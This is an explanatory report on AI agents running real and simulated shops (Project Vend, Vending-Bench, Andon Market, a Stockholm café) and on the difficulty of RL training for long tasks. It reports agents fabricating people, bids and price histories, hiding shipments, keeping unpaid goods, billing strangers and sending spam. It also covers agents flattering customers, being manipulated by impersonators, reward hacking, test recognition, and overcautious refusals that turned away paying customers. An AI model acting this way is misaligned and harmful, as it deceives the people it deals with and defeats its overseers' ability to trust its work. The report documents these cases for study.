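ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard general harness and 99.9% with the other general harness, which preserved its reasoning. Even with the standard harness, this was a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8%. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

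Knowledge of a famous game can't explain these results, but training on similar puzzles might explain some of them. The foundation believes that such training happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its benchmark. It made the private games different from the public ones to reduce that risk.

The games are also short. People can finish any of them in about 20 minutes, and most in a few minutes, while *FireRed* takes about 25 hours. An agent that learns a new puzzle quickly may still lose track of its progress over several weeks, as Opus 4.5 did in Silph Co.

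## What happened when agents ran shops?

Running a shop, like playing *Pokémon*, keeps an agent busy for weeks, but a shop also has customers, some of whom will try to get things for free. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend.

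### A month in the office shop

The first shopkeeper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that was stuck on three badges in *Pokémon Red* that spring. It ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The same staff played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and its emails could not reach anyone outside the experiment. A month of records would not fit in the context window, so Claudius kept notes, including its balance and expected cash flow.

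Claudius did some of the work well. When a customer asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It began taking pre-orders after an employee suggested them, and it refused requests for dangerous goods.

Claudius lost money mainly through its prices. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small and very heavy block of metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Customers also talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

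Claudius also ignored easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had it for free.

Corrections didn't last. An employee asked why the shop had a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

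#### The blue blazer

On 31 March 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes record a meeting that never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke, and after that it went back to selling snacks.

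Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how it ended. The setup did involve small deceptions, such as telling Claudius that it was using email when it was using Slack. The invented meeting seems to have helped Claudius recover, though it only replaced one false belief with another, and the notes were still wrong.

### Seven vending machines and a one-dollar truck

By August 2025, AI agents were running seven vending machines for Andon Labs in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the agents, which used six language models between them, had made more than $14,000 in sales to over 500 people. None had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in.

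The worst decisions came during a "happy hour" in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold every item for $1, including special orders, and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. Another customer talked it into selling him $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then into letting him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the offer made financial sense, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders.

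In another case, customers set up a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The harness showed the agent only each user's name, so it could not have told the two accounts apart however careful it was. In the Alex Turner run, by contrast, the agent had the information it needed and ignored it.

Nobody received a laptop, because a person had to complete every purchase. The human check also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which an agent tried to license algorithms for a customer who said he had a million dollars to spend. Because people blocked the agents' worst purchases, the accounts of these shops leave out the most expensive mistakes.

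### The second phase

Anthropic published the results of phase two on 18 December 2025, in a follow-up with the same main title, *Project Vend*. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock list now always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and San Francisco got a second machine.

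Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for it. Claudius had lost money on tungsten because it quoted prices before it knew its costs. Under the new procedure, its prices went up and its delivery dates got later, but both became more realistic.

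#### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, with more than 800 approvals and more than 100 denials. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those cost the shop the whole price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it.

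Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite Cash, its chief executive agent, rather than because of it. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so a customer's argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the other. Voting among copies of a model has the same weakness when every copy makes the same mistake. The two agents also spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic stopped this with firmer instructions.

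A third agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. This left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, helped by a laser engraver that Andon Labs had bought.

These changes overlapped, and Anthropic kept adjusting the setup, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. By late 2025 the customers, Anthropic's own staff, had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had learned nothing.

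#### Onions, a security guard and a false election

In one of the staff's later tricks, an engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Cash replied enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. A colleague then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract, and Cash called it off.

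When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered him a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

One mistake began with a vote on a name for the new chief executive. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. He then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes, but it thought they were for a person rather than a name and announced that Mihir was now chief executive of the business. Anthropic had to take the job back and give it to Cash.

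In each of these cases, a person noticed and corrected the error. If the agent had run the shop alone, the shop would have had an illegal contract, an underpaid guard and the wrong person in charge.

#### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try both the phase one and phase two setups because it wanted a hostile test that it did not control. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the reporters quickly manipulated the agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that they got it to give away its entire stock and that the business went bankrupt.

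The customers explain why this result differs from the steady margins in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic found that Claudius had become dependable with honest customers but was still easy for dishonest ones to exploit. Newsroom reporters looking for a story are much tougher customers than most shops face. But a shop that sells to the public can't choose its customers, and one successful trick can spread quickly.

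### A vending machine in simulation

Before it stocked any real fridges, Andon Labs had built a simulated business called Vending-Bench. In the original version, according to The Decoder, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. It orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and collects the takings. One run takes about 2,000 interactions and five to ten hours.

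The early runs often failed. Andon Labs' original paper, from early 2025, reports that every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop it rarely escaped. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, lasts a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock doesn't count. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs added problems it had met with its real vending machines. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

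The table gives average final balances as of September 2026, rounded to the nearest $100. The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
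| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |

Each average covers only five or six runs, and results vary a lot between runs, so the ranking of models with similar averages means little. But the overall rise is clear, with the record going up by about $822 a month. The best models also keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the early collapses.

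The agents still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate is calculated from an assumed income of $206 a day for 302 days. No person has shown that they could achieve it while also dealing with dishonest suppliers.

### Why simulated profits rise faster than real ones

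The simulation removes most of the work that people did in Project Vend. An agent can move stock from the storeroom to the machine with a tool call, whereas a person has to restock a real fridge. Simulated sales depend on the price, season, weather and day of the week. An agent can learn this pattern, and no customer can mislead it by pretending to be the chief executive. The simulation also supplies the customers, so the agent never has to persuade anybody to visit.

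Some of the simulated profit comes from conduct that would eventually lead a real wholesaler to stop delivering or sue. Claude Opus 5 set a record in the summer of 2026 while inventing bids from rival suppliers (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026). Of the three models Andon Labs tested in September, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

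Recognising the test can also distort an agent's score, and it seems to have lowered Claude Fable 5.2's. The model came only 12th in November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details of the benchmark's design from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, customers' complaints as exam questions, and the businesses it dealt with as possibly fake. It was partly right, since the published rules mention suppliers that cheat or fail. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for the wholesale discount. Its suspicion may have caused this caution, but the two could also be separate habits.

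Finally, the score doesn't include the cost of running the model, which a real business has to pay. For a small shop, that can be a large expense.

### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs moved on to bigger businesses in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna chose the stock, including books, candles and games. It also set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It supervised the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

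By August the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit. According to Slashdot, a reporter from the news site SFGATE who visited in September found no customers. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money but its employees were content.

One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstate its role. A co-founder of Andon Labs said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

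#### Eggs without a stove

The second business was a café in Stockholm. Mona, an agent powered by Google's Gemini, ran it while human baristas made the coffee. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.

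Ordering supplies went less well. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it ordered the bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the Hall of Shame.

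Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on the context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can't take it into account when placing new ones. That would explain the gloves, and perhaps Luna's forgotten policy, but not the eggs, because a full record of past orders would not have shown that eggs need a stove.

In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported that the café had taken in $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore attributes the spending to needless supplies, but the newspaper says much of it went to one-time setup costs, which is more plausible because gloves and napkins are cheap.

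Mona's café had probably lost trade by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days that month, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. In its first weeks the café had taken in at least $200 a day, which ten customers could match only by spending an average of $20 each. Many of the first visitors may have come to see an AI run a café, and had little reason to come back.

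#### Compared with whom?

Neither business had a comparable one run by a person to measure it against. New shops and cafés often lose money in their first months, and a person with the same lease, the same budget and no experience might have lost as much as Luna or Mona. The lack of profit after half a year is therefore weak evidence about the agents' ability. The individual mistakes are better evidence, because almost any manager would know that a café without a stove can't fry eggs.

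The agents also had advantages that an ordinary shop owner lacks. Newspapers on two continents wrote about them, and Andon Labs formally employed their staff, guaranteed the wages and was ready to intervene.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' latest experiment is closer to a controlled comparison. On 30 November 2026, three leading models each started five online businesses they had invented, with $1,000 for each business. The models had bank accounts, web hosting, email and a browser, but they could not send unsolicited messages and had to deliver within 24 hours. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen lost money. The table combines his account with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

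| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. An owner who had left the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every agent, so ranking the agents by profit over three days favored those that did little.

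Fable was the only agent that sold steadily, mainly energy reports for building permits and same-day programmes for funerals. The funeral business caused half of its losses, spending about $840 to bring in $338. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same average purchase, Fable's five businesses would have nearly broken even before paying for the model, taking in about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710. This estimate is rough because there were only eleven sales, but it suggests that Fable's problem was poor salesmanship rather than a breakdown over many steps.

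Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also reports that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that people completed tasks for some of the agents. Neon needed people least, partly because it was less scrupulous. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, while Fable refused to enter a false one. Even a capable agent would therefore still need some human help, because banks and websites require a legal person and an honest agent has to stop and ask for one.

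#### What agents did with fewer rules

In September a separate group, Bottleneck Labs, gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents spent most of their time in a sleep mode they had chosen, one of them for over 40 hours without a break. The models' computation cost Bottleneck Labs about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses.

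The AI Village, which AI Digest has run in public since April 2025, gives several agents a computer each and an open-ended goal. The first goal was to raise money for a charity of their choice, and AI Digest reported that four agents raised about $2,000 in a month. Viewers could advise the agents in a chat, and some viewers may also have donated. As with the café's first customers, it is hard to tell how much of the result came from the agents' work and how much from people's interest in the experiment.

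### Did training to be helpful cause the failures?

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems came from its training as a helpful assistant. It thinks the agents made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice rather than like a business. Andon Labs reached a similar conclusion about its seven machines. All of its agents flattered customers and gave discounts against explicit instructions, and nearly all the deception it found consisted of inventing something to please a customer. For example, when a customer asked who set the prices, one agent made up a four-person pricing team and named each member.

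Claudius's mistakes mostly favoured the customer, which supports this explanation, because random mistakes about prices would sometimes favour the shop. Reminding an agent of its profit goal also helped for a time, so the agents could apply the right standard when reminded of it.

Helpfulness doesn't explain other failures, such as the blue blazer, Mona's eggs and the failure to order the Irn-Bru, which would have pleased the customer and earned up to $85. The models of 2026 also cheated simulated suppliers, and Qwen billed real strangers who owed nothing, so they were not simply too nice. But those agents had been told to maximise money and were dealing with people who were not their customers, so the same model may still be too generous to whoever asks it for a favour.

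A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one trained as an assistant and the other to run a business, in the same shop with the same customers. Anthropic suggested in its first report that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss. In phase two it changed the tools, the instructions and the staff, but did not train a model to run a shop.

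## Why is it hard to train agents on long tasks?

To train Claudius as a shopkeeper, Anthropic would have had to let it run shops repeatedly and score each attempt. A month in the office shop produces only one profit figure, whereas a coding agent can attempt a small bug fix in minutes, and the project's tests can score the result.

### How training uses the scores

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times, and the runs differ because it chooses words partly at random. Training then strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

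One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each run with the others in its group. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, give the formula for a run's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − mean(*R*)) / (std(*R*) + ε)

*R*ₖ is the score of run *k*, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the whole group. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If two of eight runs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing run has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing run about −0.6.

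If all eight runs fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed.

### When every run fails

If an agent solves a task 1% of the time, the chance that all eight runs in a group fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The table shows how this chance changes with the success rate and group size.

| Agent's success rate | All of 8 runs fail | All of 64 runs fail | All of 128 runs fail |
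|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 28% |
| 2.5% | 82% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | practically never |

Larger groups of runs help, but 128 runs take 16 times as much compute as eight. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers. Several said they wanted practice tasks that a model already solves at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 runs.

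Long tasks often fall below that level because errors compound. An agent that gets each of 44 dependent parts right 90% of the time completes the whole task only about 1% of the time. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a pass-or-fail score, the ratio of useful signal to noise shrinks in proportion to *p*^(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of parts and *p* is the chance of getting each one right. Averaging over more runs reduces noise only by the square root of their number, so the number of runs needed grows as (1/*p*)ⁿ. At 90% per part, adding about seven parts doubles the number of runs needed.

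Long runs also make each group slow to collect. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of research papers, which can take more than 12 hours per run. If every adjustment to the model had to wait 12 hours, a hundred adjustments would take 50 days. They judged training on complete runs infeasible, so they cut the runs off early. The runs then all ended at once, and their machines sat idle while the grader worked through the queue, so the researchers started the next runs during the grading.

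### One score for hundreds of steps

Even when a group of runs includes both successes and failures, GRPO provides little information about any single step because it applies a run's advantage to every action in that run. Working out which actions led to the result is called credit assignment.

Before reinforcement learning began, the agent that Liu and colleagues trained already took an average of 733 turns to reproduce a paper. If the agent wastes an hour and still gets a good score, training reinforces the useless steps along with the useful ones. Over many runs these errors partly cancel out, because useless steps also appear in failed runs. But companies can afford the fewest runs on long tasks.

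Researchers have tried to get more information out of the same runs. In *Self-Credit* (2026), each time the model summarises its history, it cites the turns it rates as critical. Training compares the cited actions in successful and failed runs, then gives more weight to the cited turns. This method beat the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research tasks. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that estimates for single steps are noisy, so its method blends them with the score for the whole run, in a proportion that depends on the model's uncertainty at each step.

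### Why recorded human work helps less than one might expect

Instead of waiting for rare successes, developers can show the model how people do the job. The internet holds an enormous amount of finished work but little record of how people produced it. A published market report doesn't show the searches that found nothing or the drafts its author threw away. Software projects are better documented because they store successive versions of the code, but they rarely record what a programmer tried between versions.

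Records of the process seem to be scarce, judging by their prices. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on companies that sell training data, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of a user's behaviour. A record of workplace activity that includes the complete process can sell for around 10,000 yuan. These figures come from unnamed people in the industry.

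Even a complete record of an expert's work covers only the situations the expert got into, and an agent gets into others. If the expert never renamed their own chat account by accident, the record has no example of how to notice and undo the mistake.

Fu and colleagues found that imitation can even make a model worse at problems it wasn't trained on. They trained a model to copy solutions to mathematics problems written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the training problems, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right rose from 29% to 61%, more than with any other method they tried. But on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the model's success rate on a single attempt fell from 51% to 10%. Training with GRPO instead raised it to 56%. A worked solution usually leaves out the wrong turns, so the model may have learned to write tidy answers without the searching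 that leads to them. The experiment didn't involve agents or records of human work, so it is only indirect evidence about either.

Imitation worked much better for Liu and colleagues, whose examples showed every action. They collected thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the good ones and cut them into overlapping pieces that fit their model's context window. Each piece began with the task and the paper. Training on these pieces raised their agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers to reproduce, from 38.6 to 55.9 out of 100. Reinforcement learning afterwards added less than half as much.

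Recordings can teach long tasks if they are complete enough, but these came from a stronger agent, which scored 69.8 on the same benchmark. The companies with the best models have no stronger agent to copy, and for most office jobs nobody has recorded thousands of complete attempts by people.

### Starting short, or starting near the end

If a model almost never finishes a long task, it can practise on shorter ones first. *h1* (2025) chained school mathematics problems together and lengthened the chains in stages. The gains carried over to harder problems that weren't built from chains, including AIME problems, though these were also mathematics.

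Du and colleagues shorten the task by starting the agent near the end of a successful run and letting it finish. Once the agent does this reliably, they move the starting point further back, until it starts at the beginning. In the final stage, the agent explores from there, so that it also encounters situations outside the example run.

They also split the credit between the opening of a task and its continuation. The agent makes eight attempts at the opening, then tries two continuations from each distinct endpoint. Training scores an opening by how often the agent succeeds from its endpoint, compared with the average for all openings. It scores each continuation against the other one from the same point. In an online shop, an agent might find the right jacket and then order the wrong size. GRPO would count the whole run as a failure, but with split credit, the search can still earn a positive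 score if the other continuation orders the right size.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the smaller of their two models reached the following success rates.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Starting near the end only | 68.8% |
| Adding practice from the real start | 74.7% |
| Adding split credit in the first stage | 76.6% |
| Adding split credit in both stages | 80.2% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 56.8%, but Du and colleagues took that figure from an earlier paper, and GRPO had no example runs to start from. Their method also needs to restart a task from the middle, which is easy in a simulated shop but impossible once a real customer has read an email.

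The tests stopped after 15 turns in the shop and 50 in a simulated household, and the agents had trained on the same kinds of task. The results show that the method speeds up learning, but the tests didn't include jobs that take hundreds of turns.

#### From two hours to six

Liu and colleagues trained agents on runs closer in length to real projects. After the imitation stage, they used reinforcement learning with runs limited to two hours, then four, then six. The PaperBench score rose from 55.9 to 57.3, 58.7 and then 62.6. The model had also received more training by the later stages, so the longer limits may not explain the whole gain.

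The gains probably carried over to runs longer than those in training. Before this stage, the agent already averaged 8.9 hours of work in the tests, well beyond the six-hour limit.

Carry-over to other kinds of work was weaker. The table compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs solved, of 500 | 304 | 314 |
| Hard command-line tasks solved, of 48 | 7 | 8 |
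| Security tasks solved, of 300 | 15 | 23 |
| Machine-learning contests with an above-median result, of 22 | 5 | 6 |

All four results improved, but each gain is small enough to be due to chance. These tests also involve writing code or running commands, as PaperBench does, so they don't show whether practice at reproducing papers would help an agent order stock for a café.

### Rewards for progress along the way

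Scoring each step of a task would provide much more information for training than one score at the end, but someone has to do the scoring. Chen and colleagues describe a mathematics experiment in which grading every step of a solution worked significantly better than grading only the answer. The step-by-step grading required 800,000 human judgements.

Using a model as the judge is cheaper, but it can reward steps that only look plausible. Fu and colleagues tested this on artificial word problems of different lengths, using Gemini to grade whether each section of an attempt was logically consistent. On the shortest problems, the model trained this way succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 68% for a model rewarded only for its final answer.

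Their own method rewards milestones instead. It lists the intermediate results in a correct solution and gives credit each time an attempt reaches a new one. An attempt that reaches the correct answer in a different way gets credit for every milestone. Without this rule, a model could get more reward for reaching some milestones but failing to solve the problem than for solving it in a different way.

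The next table shows success rates after the same amount of training. Length is the number of links between the given facts and the answer.

| What training rewards | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| The final answer | 68% | 8% | 9% |
| Sections that seem logical | 33% | 8% | 8% |
| Milestones, one score per attempt | 76% | 33% | 9% |
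| Milestones, a score for each section | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Scoring each section of an attempt, rather than giving the whole attempt one milestone score, more than doubles success on the longest problems but doesn't help on short ones. The best method still fails on four in five of the longest problems.

Fu and colleagues tested whether gains from training on short attempts carry over to longer ones. They chose problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, trained the model with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per attempt, and then tested it with a limit of 16,000. Both trained versions beat the best competing method, so the gains extended to longer attempts.

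Surprisingly, the model did better with a limit of 4,000 tokens than with 8,000. With 8,000, it occasionally reached the answer in time, and it learned to guess early and stop. With 4,000, it never finished, so it was rewarded only for real progress. On contest problems outside the training set, training with milestones had no clear advantage over GRPO, with slightly worse results on the AIME and slightly better results on another contest.

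The method needs a correct solution for every problem and a judge that can recognise its milestones. Fu and colleagues didn't test it on agents that write software or work over many sessions.

### Another model as the examiner

Much office work has no test that a program can run. Instead, a second model can grade the work against a rubric, a written list of what good work must contain. Liu and colleagues did this for research papers, using rubrics an agent drafted from each paper and its published code.

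A rubric also makes it rarer for a group to be wasted because every agent got the same score. If eight agents all fail to reproduce a paper but one gets the data processing right, that agent scores higher than the rest, and training can reinforce what it did.

The weak point is the grading. PaperBench grades with o3-mini and rubrics written by the papers' own authors, while Liu and colleagues trained with a free model, gpt-oss-120b, as the grader and rubrics they generated automatically. They compared the two setups on three models.

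| Model graded | Official examiner and rubrics | Training examiner and rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 13.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.9 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 60.7 |

The three models rank in the same order, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that their setup is sound. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six. The training setup also gave higher scores, especially to the best model, perhaps because it missed some of the faults in work that looked good.

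The agent's final scores came from the official examiner, not the one used in training, so its improvement was not just skill at scoring well with the training examiner. To prevent cheating, Liu and colleagues also blocked access to each paper's published code, which the agent could otherwise have copied, and disabled the command for ending a task early on.

Even when a higher score reflects real improvement, the training can have side effects. Chen and colleagues cite a case in which training agents to search made them worse at following instructions.

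### Practice environments

A practice environment is a working copy of a workplace or piece of software where an agent can make mistakes without harming anyone. It comes with tasks and a way to grade them. Barber and Denain give the example of a copy of the rental site Airbnb, where the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Other environments imitate spreadsheets or Slack.

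Mathematics and coding came first because their answers were easy to check. When Barber and Denain did their interviews, copies of business software were growing quickly, and several interviewees wanted longer tasks that involve more than one program.

A simple copy of a website for agents to train on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a good imitation of a product like Slack. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that the computing needed to train on a task costs about $2,400. Buying a cheap task with a faulty grader can therefore waste more money on computing than it saves on the task.

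Faulty tasks are common. A researcher at one AI company told Barber and Denain that many environments were useless because suppliers had used AI to make buggy copies of websites. Even carefully prepared tasks can be wrong. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks OpenAI checked had substantial problems.

The buyers' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work. In coding environments, models have looked up the solution online or found it in a later version of the project that the builders had left in place. Interviewees said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking.

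Even a score with no bugs can reward the wrong behavior. For example, training Claude Opus 5 on its Vending-Bench balance would reinforce its invented bids as well as its honest bargaining.

Little public evidence shows how much training in one environment helps an agent in others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them doesn't improve other abilities as much. A researcher recommended tasks that share skills, so that learning one helps with the next, but neither person gave measurements.

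### What companies spend on practice

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This is the best-known figure for such spending, and people often mistakenly repeat it as money Anthropic had already spent.

*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investment firm Wing VC, gives a much lower estimate. It puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three to five times into 2026. Even the top of that range would be less than $500 million. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic builds itself. Both figures could be accurate if Anthropic planned to build a lot in-house or later scaled back.

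Other figures include more than spending on training environments. The data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). But Mercor mainly sells the work of experts who write and grade answers. Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) reports that it bought the environment builder Deeptune only in July. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but nobody has estimated how much of this goes to environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

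These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion in less than two weeks, although much of the computing serves customers.

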